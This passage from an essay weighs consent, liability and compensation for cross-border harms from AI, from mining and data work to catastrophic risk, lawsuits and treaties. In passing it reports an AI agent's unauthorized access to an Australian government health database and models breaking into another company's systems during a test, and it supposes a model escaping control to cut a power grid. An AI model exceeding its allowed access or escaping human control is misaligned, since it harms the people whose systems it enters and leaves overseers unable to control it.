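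Some communities' refusals have been respected. India's Supreme Court ordered that villages in the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India be heard on a proposed bauxite mine. In 2013, twelve village assemblies rejected the mine, and the government then refused the company permission. The court's order probably mattered as much as the vote.

Mongabay's *At the U.N., mining groups tout protections for Indigenous peoples* (2025) describes how some Indigenous groups opposed a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada, on a site where US cavalry massacred Indigenous people in 1865. Construction began in 2023 after US courts declined to stop it. In Cajamarca, a Colombian farming town without Indigenous status, 98 percent of voters rejected a gold mine in 2017, and the company suspended the project. The next year, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that towns could not ban mining by popular vote.

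Nobody appears to publish a worldwide count of refusals that were honored. Indigenous organizations think the record is poor. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *From commitments to reality* (2026) describes a wide gap between recognizing the right and respecting it, and a paper from the United Nations forum on Indigenous issues warns that mining for the energy transition is becoming a systematic violation of Indigenous rights. Both bodies exist to advocate for those rights, but the industry's own wording supports their criticism.

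### The right to be heard

Two regional treaties give the public rights to environmental information, participation and access to courts, but no right to refuse a project. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 covers mainly Europe and Central Asia. The Escazú Agreement, in force since 2021, covers Latin America and the Caribbean and also requires governments to protect environmental activists.

Mexico is a party to the Escazú Agreement, which gives its residents the right to ask about a data center's water use and get an answer, but the groups that asked in Querétaro got none.

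The Aarhus Convention also protects people in other countries. In 2017 the committee that hears complaints under the convention found that Britain had not given the German public a reasonable chance to learn about and comment on the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Germans faced only a remote chance of harm from an accident there. Britain went ahead with the plant, and the convention would have let it do so even over German objections.

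### Applying these models to an AI catastrophe

| Model | Who may refuse | What a refusal stops | Problem for catastrophic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention | Importing government | A shipment of waste | Nothing crosses a border before the harm |
| Rotterdam Convention | Importing government | Imports of a listed chemical | A ban on a model does not keep out its effects |
| Indigenous consent | An Indigenous people | A project on its land, if the state or company complies | The danger is not tied to land |
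| Aarhus and Escazú | Nobody | Nothing directly | Neither was written for model training |

A version of the Basel procedure for AI could require a company to notify governments of the risks before it trains a new model. But every country would count as an importer, so a refusal by one would stop the model for all. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 14 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 1 in 20,000. Some governments would also withhold consent to win unrelated concessions.

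Requiring unanimity would not always favor caution, as the asbestos dispute shows. When a dangerous activity is allowed by default, one country's veto can keep it going. The default therefore matters more than the right to refuse, and at present developers can train a model unless a government forbids it.

The participation treaties are easier to adapt because they create no veto. A government could publish a developer's safety evidence before licensing a large training run and accept comments from people abroad, as Britain should have done for Germans. A Malawian scientist could then point out a mistake, though Malawi would have no power over the decision.

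### The paralysis problem

The trouble with giving everyone a veto extends beyond AI. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that a driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die in an accident, and that a household burning coal slightly damages its neighbors' health. If each person could refuse all such risks, the result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

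An obvious remedy is to ignore risks below some threshold, but Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could specify one. If stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, then a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights no matter how small it is. It is hard to see why a harm that might not happen should need a minimum probability to do the same. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that without a good account of the threshold, the problem seems fatal to the idea of a right against having risks imposed on us.

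Adding up everyone's gains and losses avoids paralysis but can treat individuals badly. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The factory can send in a repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes and ten if the gas is vented. Hansson thinks it could still be reasonable not to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

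The usual defense of expected value is also weaker for catastrophes. Minimizing expected deaths on the roads saves lives in the long run because there are so many accidents that luck averages out, but luck can't average out over a single event that threatens everyone.

### A farmer and a shareholder

If AI carried a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 percent of humanity, a farmer in Malawi who earns nothing from AI and a shareholder in California who earns a great deal would each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. The main answers to the paralysis problem have different implications for the farmer.

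Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the actor pays those who are harmed, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed. Paying only victims is simpler, but a farmer who is killed cannot collect, and a developer might be unable to pay. Paying everyone exposed would be fairer to the farmer but, as Nozick saw, enormously cumbersome. Nobody now pays her for bearing the risk, so she has a good complaint under his theory.

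Nozick also argued that people who lose an important freedom for the sake of others' safety deserve compensation. For example, someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive should be compensated, but a manufacturer barred from an especially dangerous process should not be if it has other ways to make money. By the same reasoning, a government that stopped a developer from training a dangerous model would owe it nothing if the company could still sell safer ones.

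Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, then asks when an exception is justified. A benefit to someone else is not enough. But a rule that every risky act must benefit the person it exposes would ban almost all traffic. He therefore accepts risks that belong to a social system of risk-taking, as long as the system benefits each person in it and gives each a fair share of the advantages. Drivers, for example, put up with the risks of one another's driving.

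If the system includes only frontier AI, the farmer bears the risk and gets nothing, so imposing that risk on her fails Hansson's rule. A defender of AI could count a wider system that includes the vaccines and phones she already uses. That system may well benefit her, but she could still object that her share is unfair and that she has no comparable power to endanger the shareholder. A useful AI tutor for her children would strengthen the developer's case but not settle it.

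Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any rule that allowed it. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. To handle risk, *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops the view that we should judge a person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with the paralyzed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. About 1,000 children will die if the doctors use the risky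 vaccine, but the doctors can tell every parent that they chose what was best for that child.

Nobody can say this to the farmer, because the risk brings her no benefit. Her complaint would have to be weighed directly against the shareholder's. Judged on prospects alone, hers may be weaker, since Americans accept roughly twelve times her risk every year on the roads, and stopping development would cost the shareholder real income. If the 0.1 percent chance were a chance of extinction, however, her complaint would be a hundred times as strong, and the shareholder would share it. The answer depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

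Rüger also objects to Frick's view itself, using this case. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of weaker glass. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside and lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is by far the strongest and contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque and no one knows who is in the weak one, shooting at it gives each hostage higher expected well-being (about 9.62 against 9.52), so Frick's view lets one person die. Rüger finds it implausible that making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

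**Judging by outcomes.** Other contractualists judge a risk by the position people will be in after the expected harm has happened. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, takes the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who does not fly and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people like Jeb each face a one-in-a-million chance of the same injury. Before the accident Jeb's complaint is tiny, but somebody is almost certain to be injured, and that person's complaint is much stronger than a passenger's. Judging by outcomes would therefore forbid air travel unless the victims received enough compensation.

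This view may not protect the farmer in Malawi, because her case differs from Jeb's. Falling debris strikes people independently, so the chance that nobody in his group is hurt is about 1 in 22,000. An AI catastrophe would strike millions at once or nobody, and in the illustration there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when at least one victim is almost certain, and allows that contractualists may discount harms that are not foreseeable. On that definition, the outcome view condemns uncompensated deaths at Rubaya more clearly than a small risk of catastrophe.

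Two further proposals try to resolve the dispute. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harm that results and the burden of living under the risk, so the farmer would have a complaint even if nothing happened. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance. If a finished model already has a hidden tendency that will lead to disaster, much of the uncertainty is ignorance, so the farmer's complaint would keep more of its strength.

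Hansson's rule seems the most useful of these for AI, because we can use it to see what is wrong with the farmer's position without knowing a precise probability. She has neither a fair share of the gains nor a say. Sharing the gains could answer her complaint about a small risk, but no share would make a large chance of extinction acceptable to her.

### Who could agree for everyone?

A national government is the most obvious body to speak for the farmer, since governments already accept risks for their citizens. Elections give it some authority, although voters rarely choose a government for its AI policy, and many governments face no free elections. The government must also be able to refuse the risk. Saeri and colleagues found that, even with practical precautions, five AI risks still had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, a level that would be intolerable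 under many risk-governance frameworks. A government that also found this intolerable could regulate developers on its own soil but not those abroad.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs. According to the proposal, developers who fear one another face a collective action problem. A common limit would let them all stop without losing to a rival. Other countries would gain protection, but the most powerful members would have the most control over whether to lift the limits.

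Most countries have had little part in making AI rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue open to every government, but neither can stop a company from training a model. Giving more countries a say might also lead to less caution than campaigners expect, because poorer countries may come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, a possibility Abungu and colleagues consider.

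Company boards are closer to the decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of its board. But the trustees choose their own successors, so nobody in Malawi or Kenya has a vote. Giving outsiders a few board seats would help only if they could see the safety evidence and block a decision, and if the people exposed could choose or remove them.

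Citizens' assemblies address the lack of information better than elections do. Organizers choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts and debate before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and voters ended the constitutional ban the next year. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate, but no electorate could vote on its proposals. It had one member for about every 80 million people, so a country the size of Malawi would usually have had none.

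### Polls

A survey can reach far more people than an assembly. In spring 2025 the American pollster Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. A median of 55 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States, and 27 percent trusted China. For a 2025 report, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation.

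Neither result amounts to consent or refusal. Pew asked about daily life, not about a chance of mass death, and people worried about their jobs may have given the same answer as people worried about extinction. Many respondents also knew little about AI. Only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. Pew did not survey Congo.

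Better poll questions would not turn the results into consent. Even if 80 percent of Kenyans, fully informed, told a pollster that they accepted a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, they would have no right to accept it for the other 20 percent. And if 80 percent said no, no developer would have to stop. Polls are more useful for testing other people's claims to speak for the public. A government that tells a summit its citizens want AI developed as fast as possible should be able to cite a survey showing that they do.

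## Can those harmed hold anyone liable across borders?

People harmed by a risk they never agreed to can still sue. To get compensation from a foreign company, they have to identify a defendant, find a court that will hear the case, prove that the defendant broke a legal duty and caused the injury, and collect the award. If they fail at any step they get nothing, and the AI supply chain makes every step harder.

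### Finding a defendant

The widow of a digger at Rubaya has no obvious company to sue. The rebels who control the site will not answer a summons, and the trader who bought her husband's ore probably could not pay. The companies that could pay are several sales away from the pit.

In 2019, Congolese former child miners and relatives of children who had died in cobalt mines sued Apple, Dell, Microsoft, Tesla and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Washington. They relied on an American law that lets victims sue anyone who profits from taking part in a "venture" that they knew, or should have known, used forced labor. In March 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that a company does not take part in a venture with a mine by buying cobalt through a global supply chain. Microsoft and Alphabet run many of the data centers behind AI, and Dell sells AI servers,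 so the ruling covers much of the industry.

A company is not automatically liable for harm from a mine its subsidiary runs, because the law treats the two companies as separate. The leading case on when a parent can be liable is *Vedanta v. Lungowe*. More than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that the Nchanga copper mine had polluted their water and land. They sued the Zambian company that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that a parent can owe its own duty to people near a subsidiary's mine if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations, or publicly claims to. Vedanta had published reports describing its oversight of environmental standards at its mines, so the villagers had an arguable case. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

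The ruling gives a parent company a reason to promise less. It also does little for the widow at Rubaya, since NVIDIA owns no mines. But the judges based the duty on what a company does, not on how many shares it holds. A data worker could therefore try the same argument against a client that writes the instructions, sets the targets and audits the workplace.

### Finding a court

Anyone can sue an American company in its home state, but the judge may dismiss the case if a foreign court is better suited to hear it. An American court dismissed the Bhopal case under this doctrine, called *forum non conveniens*.

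In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's government took over the victims' claims and sued in New York, arguing that its own courts were too slow and inexperienced for a case of that size. Union Carbide answered that Indian courts were capable. In 1986 the judge sided with the company, mainly because the witnesses and documents were in India, but required it to accept the authority of the Indian courts. The government then sought about $3.3 billion in India and settled in 1989 for $470 million. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

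Moving the case to India probably reduced the compensation, since American juries tend to award far more than Indian judges did at the time. The judge's reasons for moving it would apply just as easily to a claim that Kenyan moderators filed in California, because the workers, their doctors and their supervisors are in Nairobi.

English judges were more sympathetic to the villagers in the Vedanta case. They accepted that Zambia was the natural place for the trial but kept the case in London because the villagers were unlikely to find the money and experienced lawyers they needed at home. Courts in the European Union generally cannot refuse to hear a claim against a company based in their country because a court outside the EU would be more convenient. These rules help people harmed by European companies, but most frontier developers are American.

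Some claimants do better suing in their own country. In the moderators' cases, Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2024. A separate petition tests how far the Kenyan courts' jurisdiction extends. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the case of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in northern Ethiopia. During the Tigray war, Facebook users identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party, and on 3 November 2021 gunmen shot him dead outside his home. His son Abrham sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal institute. They say that Facebook's algorithms spread the hate speech.

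Sued in Kenya over a killing in Ethiopia, Meta replied that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. In 2025 the High Court ruled against Meta because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. The judge also found the issues important enough for a bench of several judges. So a Kenyan court may decide the claim because Meta had placed data work in Kenya.

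That reasoning gives countries that host data work some legal power over the client, but the client can leave. Sama stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the filing. If it had stopped earlier, the petitioners might have lost this ground for suing in Kenya. Companies may also choose countries whose courts are less willing to hear such claims. Kenya's government has noticed the danger to outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side. In 2024 the government backed a bill to make outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, liable for workers' claims.

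Almost four years after the filing, the two sides were still arguing over what evidence the petition could include. The High Court scheduled a hearing on that question for 12 November 2026.

### Proving breach and causation

In December 2024, Congo's government filed criminal complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium. It accused them of using minerals stolen and smuggled by armed groups fighting in eastern Congo, and of hiding this behind certification schemes. Apple denied the accusations and said it had told its suppliers to stop buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda. French prosecutors closed the complaint in early 2025 because they found too little evidence of an offense. Belgium appointed an investigating judge, who does not appear to have announced any result.

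Prosecutors can demand company records, which private claimants often cannot. But there may be no record linking a particular phone or server to a particular mine, because smelters blend ore from many mines. If a claimant has to prove that a particular company's purchase led to a particular death, blending makes that nearly impossible.

Data workers can prove causation more easily. They know who the client was, and a psychiatrist can examine them. Their difficulty is showing that the job, rather than something earlier in life, made them ill. A medical check before the first shift would help settle this and would protect honest employers as well as workers.

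In the Ethiopian case, Meta can point out that other people wrote the posts and fired the gun. The petitioners therefore need evidence about Meta's own choices. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred milder steps to deleting hateful posts because deletions could lower a measure of user engagement. Proof of this would be strong evidence of breach, but the petitioners would still have to connect the choice to the killing.

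### Collecting the money

A judgment is only useful in a country where the defendant has assets to seize. The oil company Chevron has resisted paying one for years. Ecuadorian villagers sued Texaco, which Chevron later bought, in New York over oil pollution in the Amazon. The American courts sent the case to Ecuador, where the villagers won $9.5 billion, but Chevron had no assets there. A New York judge then found that the villagers' lawyers had obtained the judgment through fraud and bribery and barred them from collecting it in the United States. Courts in Canada, Brazil and Argentina also refused to enforce the judgment.

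A Kenyan judgment against Meta could also be hard to enforce, even without any fraud. If Meta refused to pay and had little property in Kenya, the claimants would have to go to California, where courts usually enforce foreign money judgments but can refuse if the foreign court lacked proper authority over the defendant. Meta could then argue again that a contractor's office in Nairobi did not give the Kenyan court that authority. The Hague Judgments Convention, in force since 2023, makes enforcement easier among its members, but the United States has signed but not ratified it.

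| Case | Where claimants sued | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal victims v. Union Carbide | United States, then India | Settled for $470 million in 1989 |
| Zambian villagers v. Vedanta | England | Settled in 2021 |
| Congolese families v. Apple and others | United States | Dismissed, and upheld on appeal in 2024 |
| Congo v. Apple subsidiaries | France and Belgium | Closed in France, no public result in Belgium |
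| Ethiopian petitioners v. Meta | Kenya | Jurisdiction upheld, no trial |
| Moderators v. Meta and Sama | Kenya | Jurisdiction upheld, no trial |

None of these claimants has won a final judgment that a company was liable. Only two groups received money, each from a company that settled after a court accepted the case. A ruling on jurisdiction can therefore help claimants get compensation, even though it doesn't determine liability.

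The High Court in London went further in November 2025, when it found the mining company BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of a tailings dam in Brazil, which killed 19 people. BHP said it would appeal. The dam belonged to a joint venture that BHP half owned, so the ruling is more useful to people living below a multinational's dam than to people who dig ore by hand.

### European statutes

Legislators can remove some of these obstacles. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to act on what they find. The original version also required every member state to let victims sue companies that failed to do so.

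Amendments that the EU completed in early 2026 removed most of that second part. The duty now applies only from July 2029 and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, or to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Meta are well above that threshold. The amendments also removed the common European rule on civil liability, so a victim's right to sue depends on each country's law. Since 2017, for example, France has let people claim damages from large companies that neglect their supply chains, but claimants must prove causation.

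People outside the EU can still use the directive in one way, by reporting a concern to a European supervisory authority. Anyone can do this, including a union in Nairobi or a women's group at Rubaya. The authority can investigate and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the fine does not go to whoever complained.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives individuals a direct claim for harm from defective products, including software and AI, that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, meaning the defendant must pay even if it was not careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of personal data. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link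 if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can often sue the importer or the maker's representative in the EU.

The directive does not limit claims to EU residents, but it will seldom help people elsewhere. When a product injures someone, European courts usually apply the law of the country where the victim lives, provided the product was on sale there. A Nairobi resident harmed by a chatbot would normally rely on Kenyan law, even in a German court. Moderators and miners have no claim under the directive because their injuries come from making the product, not from a defect in it. Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's models broke in during a test, because the directive excludes claims by companies and because those models were not on the market.

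### Claims between governments

A government can take up a claim that its citizens cannot pursue themselves. In the classic example, the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The farmers had no good way to sue in either country, so the United States and Canada agreed to let a tribunal decide. It awarded $78,000 for damage after 1932, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. In 1941 the tribunal held that a country may not allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

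International courts have since widened this into a duty to take proper care to prevent significant cross-border harm, so harm alone does not put a government in breach. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that the duty applies to climate change, even though many countries contribute to the warming.

The International Law Commission, a group of experts who draft legal rules for the United Nations, has written two texts on dangerous but lawful activities. Under its 2001 articles on prevention, governments should license such activities in advance, assess the risk to other countries, and notify and consult the countries likely to be harmed, though those countries get no veto. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits catastrophic AI risk well. Under the Commission's 2006 principles, victims should also receive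 prompt and adequate compensation, and the operator should be liable without proof of fault. Neither text is a treaty, but the 2001 articles partly reflect rules that already bind governments.

The 2001 articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", so they may not cover every AI accident. According to the Commission's commentary, the harm has to flow from the physical nature of the activity and not from a later human decision. It gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which does not by itself lead to the weapons' use. On that reading, the articles would cover a virus that leaked from an AI-run laboratory, but probably not one that a terrorist designed with a chatbot. A model that escaped control and shut down a foreign power grid is hard to classify because the cause would be software, even though people would die in hospitals without power.

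The articles are a poor fit for the AI incidents so far. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several, including an AI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. The agent was OpenAI's, so an American company's risk reached people in Australia. But an intrusion into a database has no obvious physical consequences, and Australia would also have to show that the United States had failed to take proper care.

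Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A government that knows of a serious danger and relies on voluntary promises is in a weaker position than one that inspects. But the United States could still argue that it did enough, because nobody has settled what proper care means for AI.

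The Space Liability Convention of 1972 avoids this argument. A country must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a space object that it launches, or that a private company launches from its territory, even if no one was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The convention would apply if an orbiting data center fell and caused damage on the ground, but almost certainly not if an AI model running on it hacked a bank, because the harm would come from the software and not from the object.

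Governments could write a similar treaty for AI that made a developer's home country pay for harm abroad, but the United States and China, which have the most to lose from it, would have to agree. Their consent matters even under present law, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one, so Malawi could have a good claim against either country but no court to hear it.

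### When a careful developer builds something dangerous

Most claims for accidental injury depend on negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. If a developer skips a $1 million test that would have removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion in harm, a victim has a good case, because skipping the test was careless when the expected harm was $10 million. But if the developer runs every known test and the same chance remains because nobody knows how to remove it, the victim has trouble naming anything the developer should have done differently.

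The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts are unlikely to find a developer negligent simply for building a model. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat the decision to train an advanced model the same way. Negligence law would therefore leave victims to bear the risk that remains after the usual precautions, and with frontier AI that may be most of the risk.

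Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they already do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. American law calls these activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can seriously harm others even when done carefully. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait until someone invented them. India's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for hazardous industry in 1986, two years after the Bhopal gas leak.

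Strict liability works badly for the largest harms because a company may be unable to pay the damages a court could award. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by releasing a model early, and the release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. If the company could pay in full, its expected liability would be $10 million and it would wait. If it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected liability would be only $2 million and it would release the model.

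Weil proposes that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. If there were ten of these near misses for every such catastrophe, the chance of a near miss would be 1 in 1,000, and an $8 billion penalty for each would bring the expected liability back to $10 million.

The method depends on how many near misses come before a catastrophe. With a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion. If ten near misses came first and the company paid the full $20 billion it can afford for each, its expected liability would be only $22 million. Covering the expected harm would take about 500. Weil acknowledges that the remedy fails if near misses are rare, and he would then consider requiring official approval before release. The 2026 break-ins show that near misses happen, but not how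 many to expect for each catastrophe.

Critics also object that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability. This is convincing for benefits that customers buy, but less so for benefits that spread for free, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use. A developer that paid for all the harm and collected only part of the benefit would sometimes hold back a model that was good for the world.

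The doctrine may also not fit AI. A defendant could argue that AI is no longer uncommon, since ordinary people use it every day, though the better comparison is probably with training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Punitive damages are a bigger legal problem because American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has warned against awards more than nine times the compensatory damages. A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents that bring penalties without making a catastrophe any less likely.

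Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and Weil admits that a judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that has few assets where the victims live. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. For a victim in Malawi, such a treaty could matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

Victims also need evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers reveal so little about how they build and test models that outsiders cannot check their safety claims or assign responsibility after an accident. They point to medicine, where patients already struggle to show whether a doctor or an AI tool made the mistake. Claimants would have even less evidence if a model had acted on its own.

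Kierans and colleagues see some hope in voluntary standards, because American courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable care. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for having no working radio, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could likewise decide that a careful developer follows the guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, which include having a plan to halt a system that is too dangerous. Under that standard, a developer without such a plan is already in breach of its duty of care.

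The argument is attractive, but it helps only if the missing plan led to the harm. A developer with a good plan that failed would win. The fuller records the paper proposes would help claimants under both fault-based and strict liability, because both require them to prove causation. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a planned AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk AI and presume fault if they refused. The EU's new product liability rules fill part of that gap, but only for the individuals and kinds of damage they cover.

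### Suing before the harm

On 12 November 2026, four US nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court to stop frontier development before it causes a catastrophe. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control.

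Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
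- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for serious interference with the health, safety or property of the public. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who spoke of "civilization destruction". These statements make it hard for the companies to deny the danger, but a judge may want more than executives' opinions before stopping an industry.

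The nonprofits must also show that they themselves lost money or property because of the companies, as this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument is a serious one. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that other lawyers already doubted that anyone could sue before a disaster.

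Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, and no ruling appears to have followed. OpenAI's response to an earlier case gives some idea of the likely defense. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models, and that safety policy should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. The pause ended on 1 October, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

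AI users in Florida and California are suing for nearly the opposite. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A court order to stop would protect the companies from that accusation better than a voluntary agreement does.

Nobody outside the United States is a plaintiff in the nonprofits' case, and the nonprofits do not claim to represent anyone abroad. They cite the Australian database only as an example of the danger. The law they sued under allows court orders and the return of money but not damages, so Australia would get no compensation for the intrusion if they won. A freeze would protect a farmer in Malawi as much as a Californian, at least from these five developers. A California court could not impose one on a company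 in China that does no business in the state. If the nonprofits settled for something weaker than a freeze, the farmer would have no say in the terms.

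## Could compensation cover the harm?

If a farmer in Malawi won a lawsuit over an AI accident, her compensation would still depend on what the developer could pay. It would also depend on how much the court thought she had lost, and courts usually award less for the same injury to a poorer person.

### Paying for harm and paying for exposure

Suppose a plant gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal illness, so about ten will die, and everyone agrees to value a death at $10 million. The company could pay each bereaved family $10 million, or pay all 10,000 neighbors $10,000 each before anyone falls ill. Either way, it expects to spend $100 million.

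Compensation paid after the harm goes to the people who suffered the loss. The company also pays more if it understated the danger, because the total triples if 30 people die instead of ten. But families have to prove what caused the illness, which was the obstacle for the parents of Samsung's chip workers. The people who die also receive nothing.

Payment for exposure needs no such proof, and it is the only kind of compensation that someone who later dies can spend. But $10,000 is far too little for a family that loses a parent. The neighbors could use it to buy $10 million of life insurance at a fair price, though no insurer is likely to offer that policy to a digger at Rubaya.

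Money can replace wages or pay for a psychiatrist or a new well, but it cannot restore a life, and it does not give people the say they should have had in the decision.

### Valuing deaths in different countries

Courts usually base damages for a death largely on the income the victim would have provided. Regulators instead use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of more than $13 million in 2024. Both methods give lower figures for poorer people, who earn less and can pay less for safety. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that the value of a statistical life averaged about $107,000 in low-income countries.

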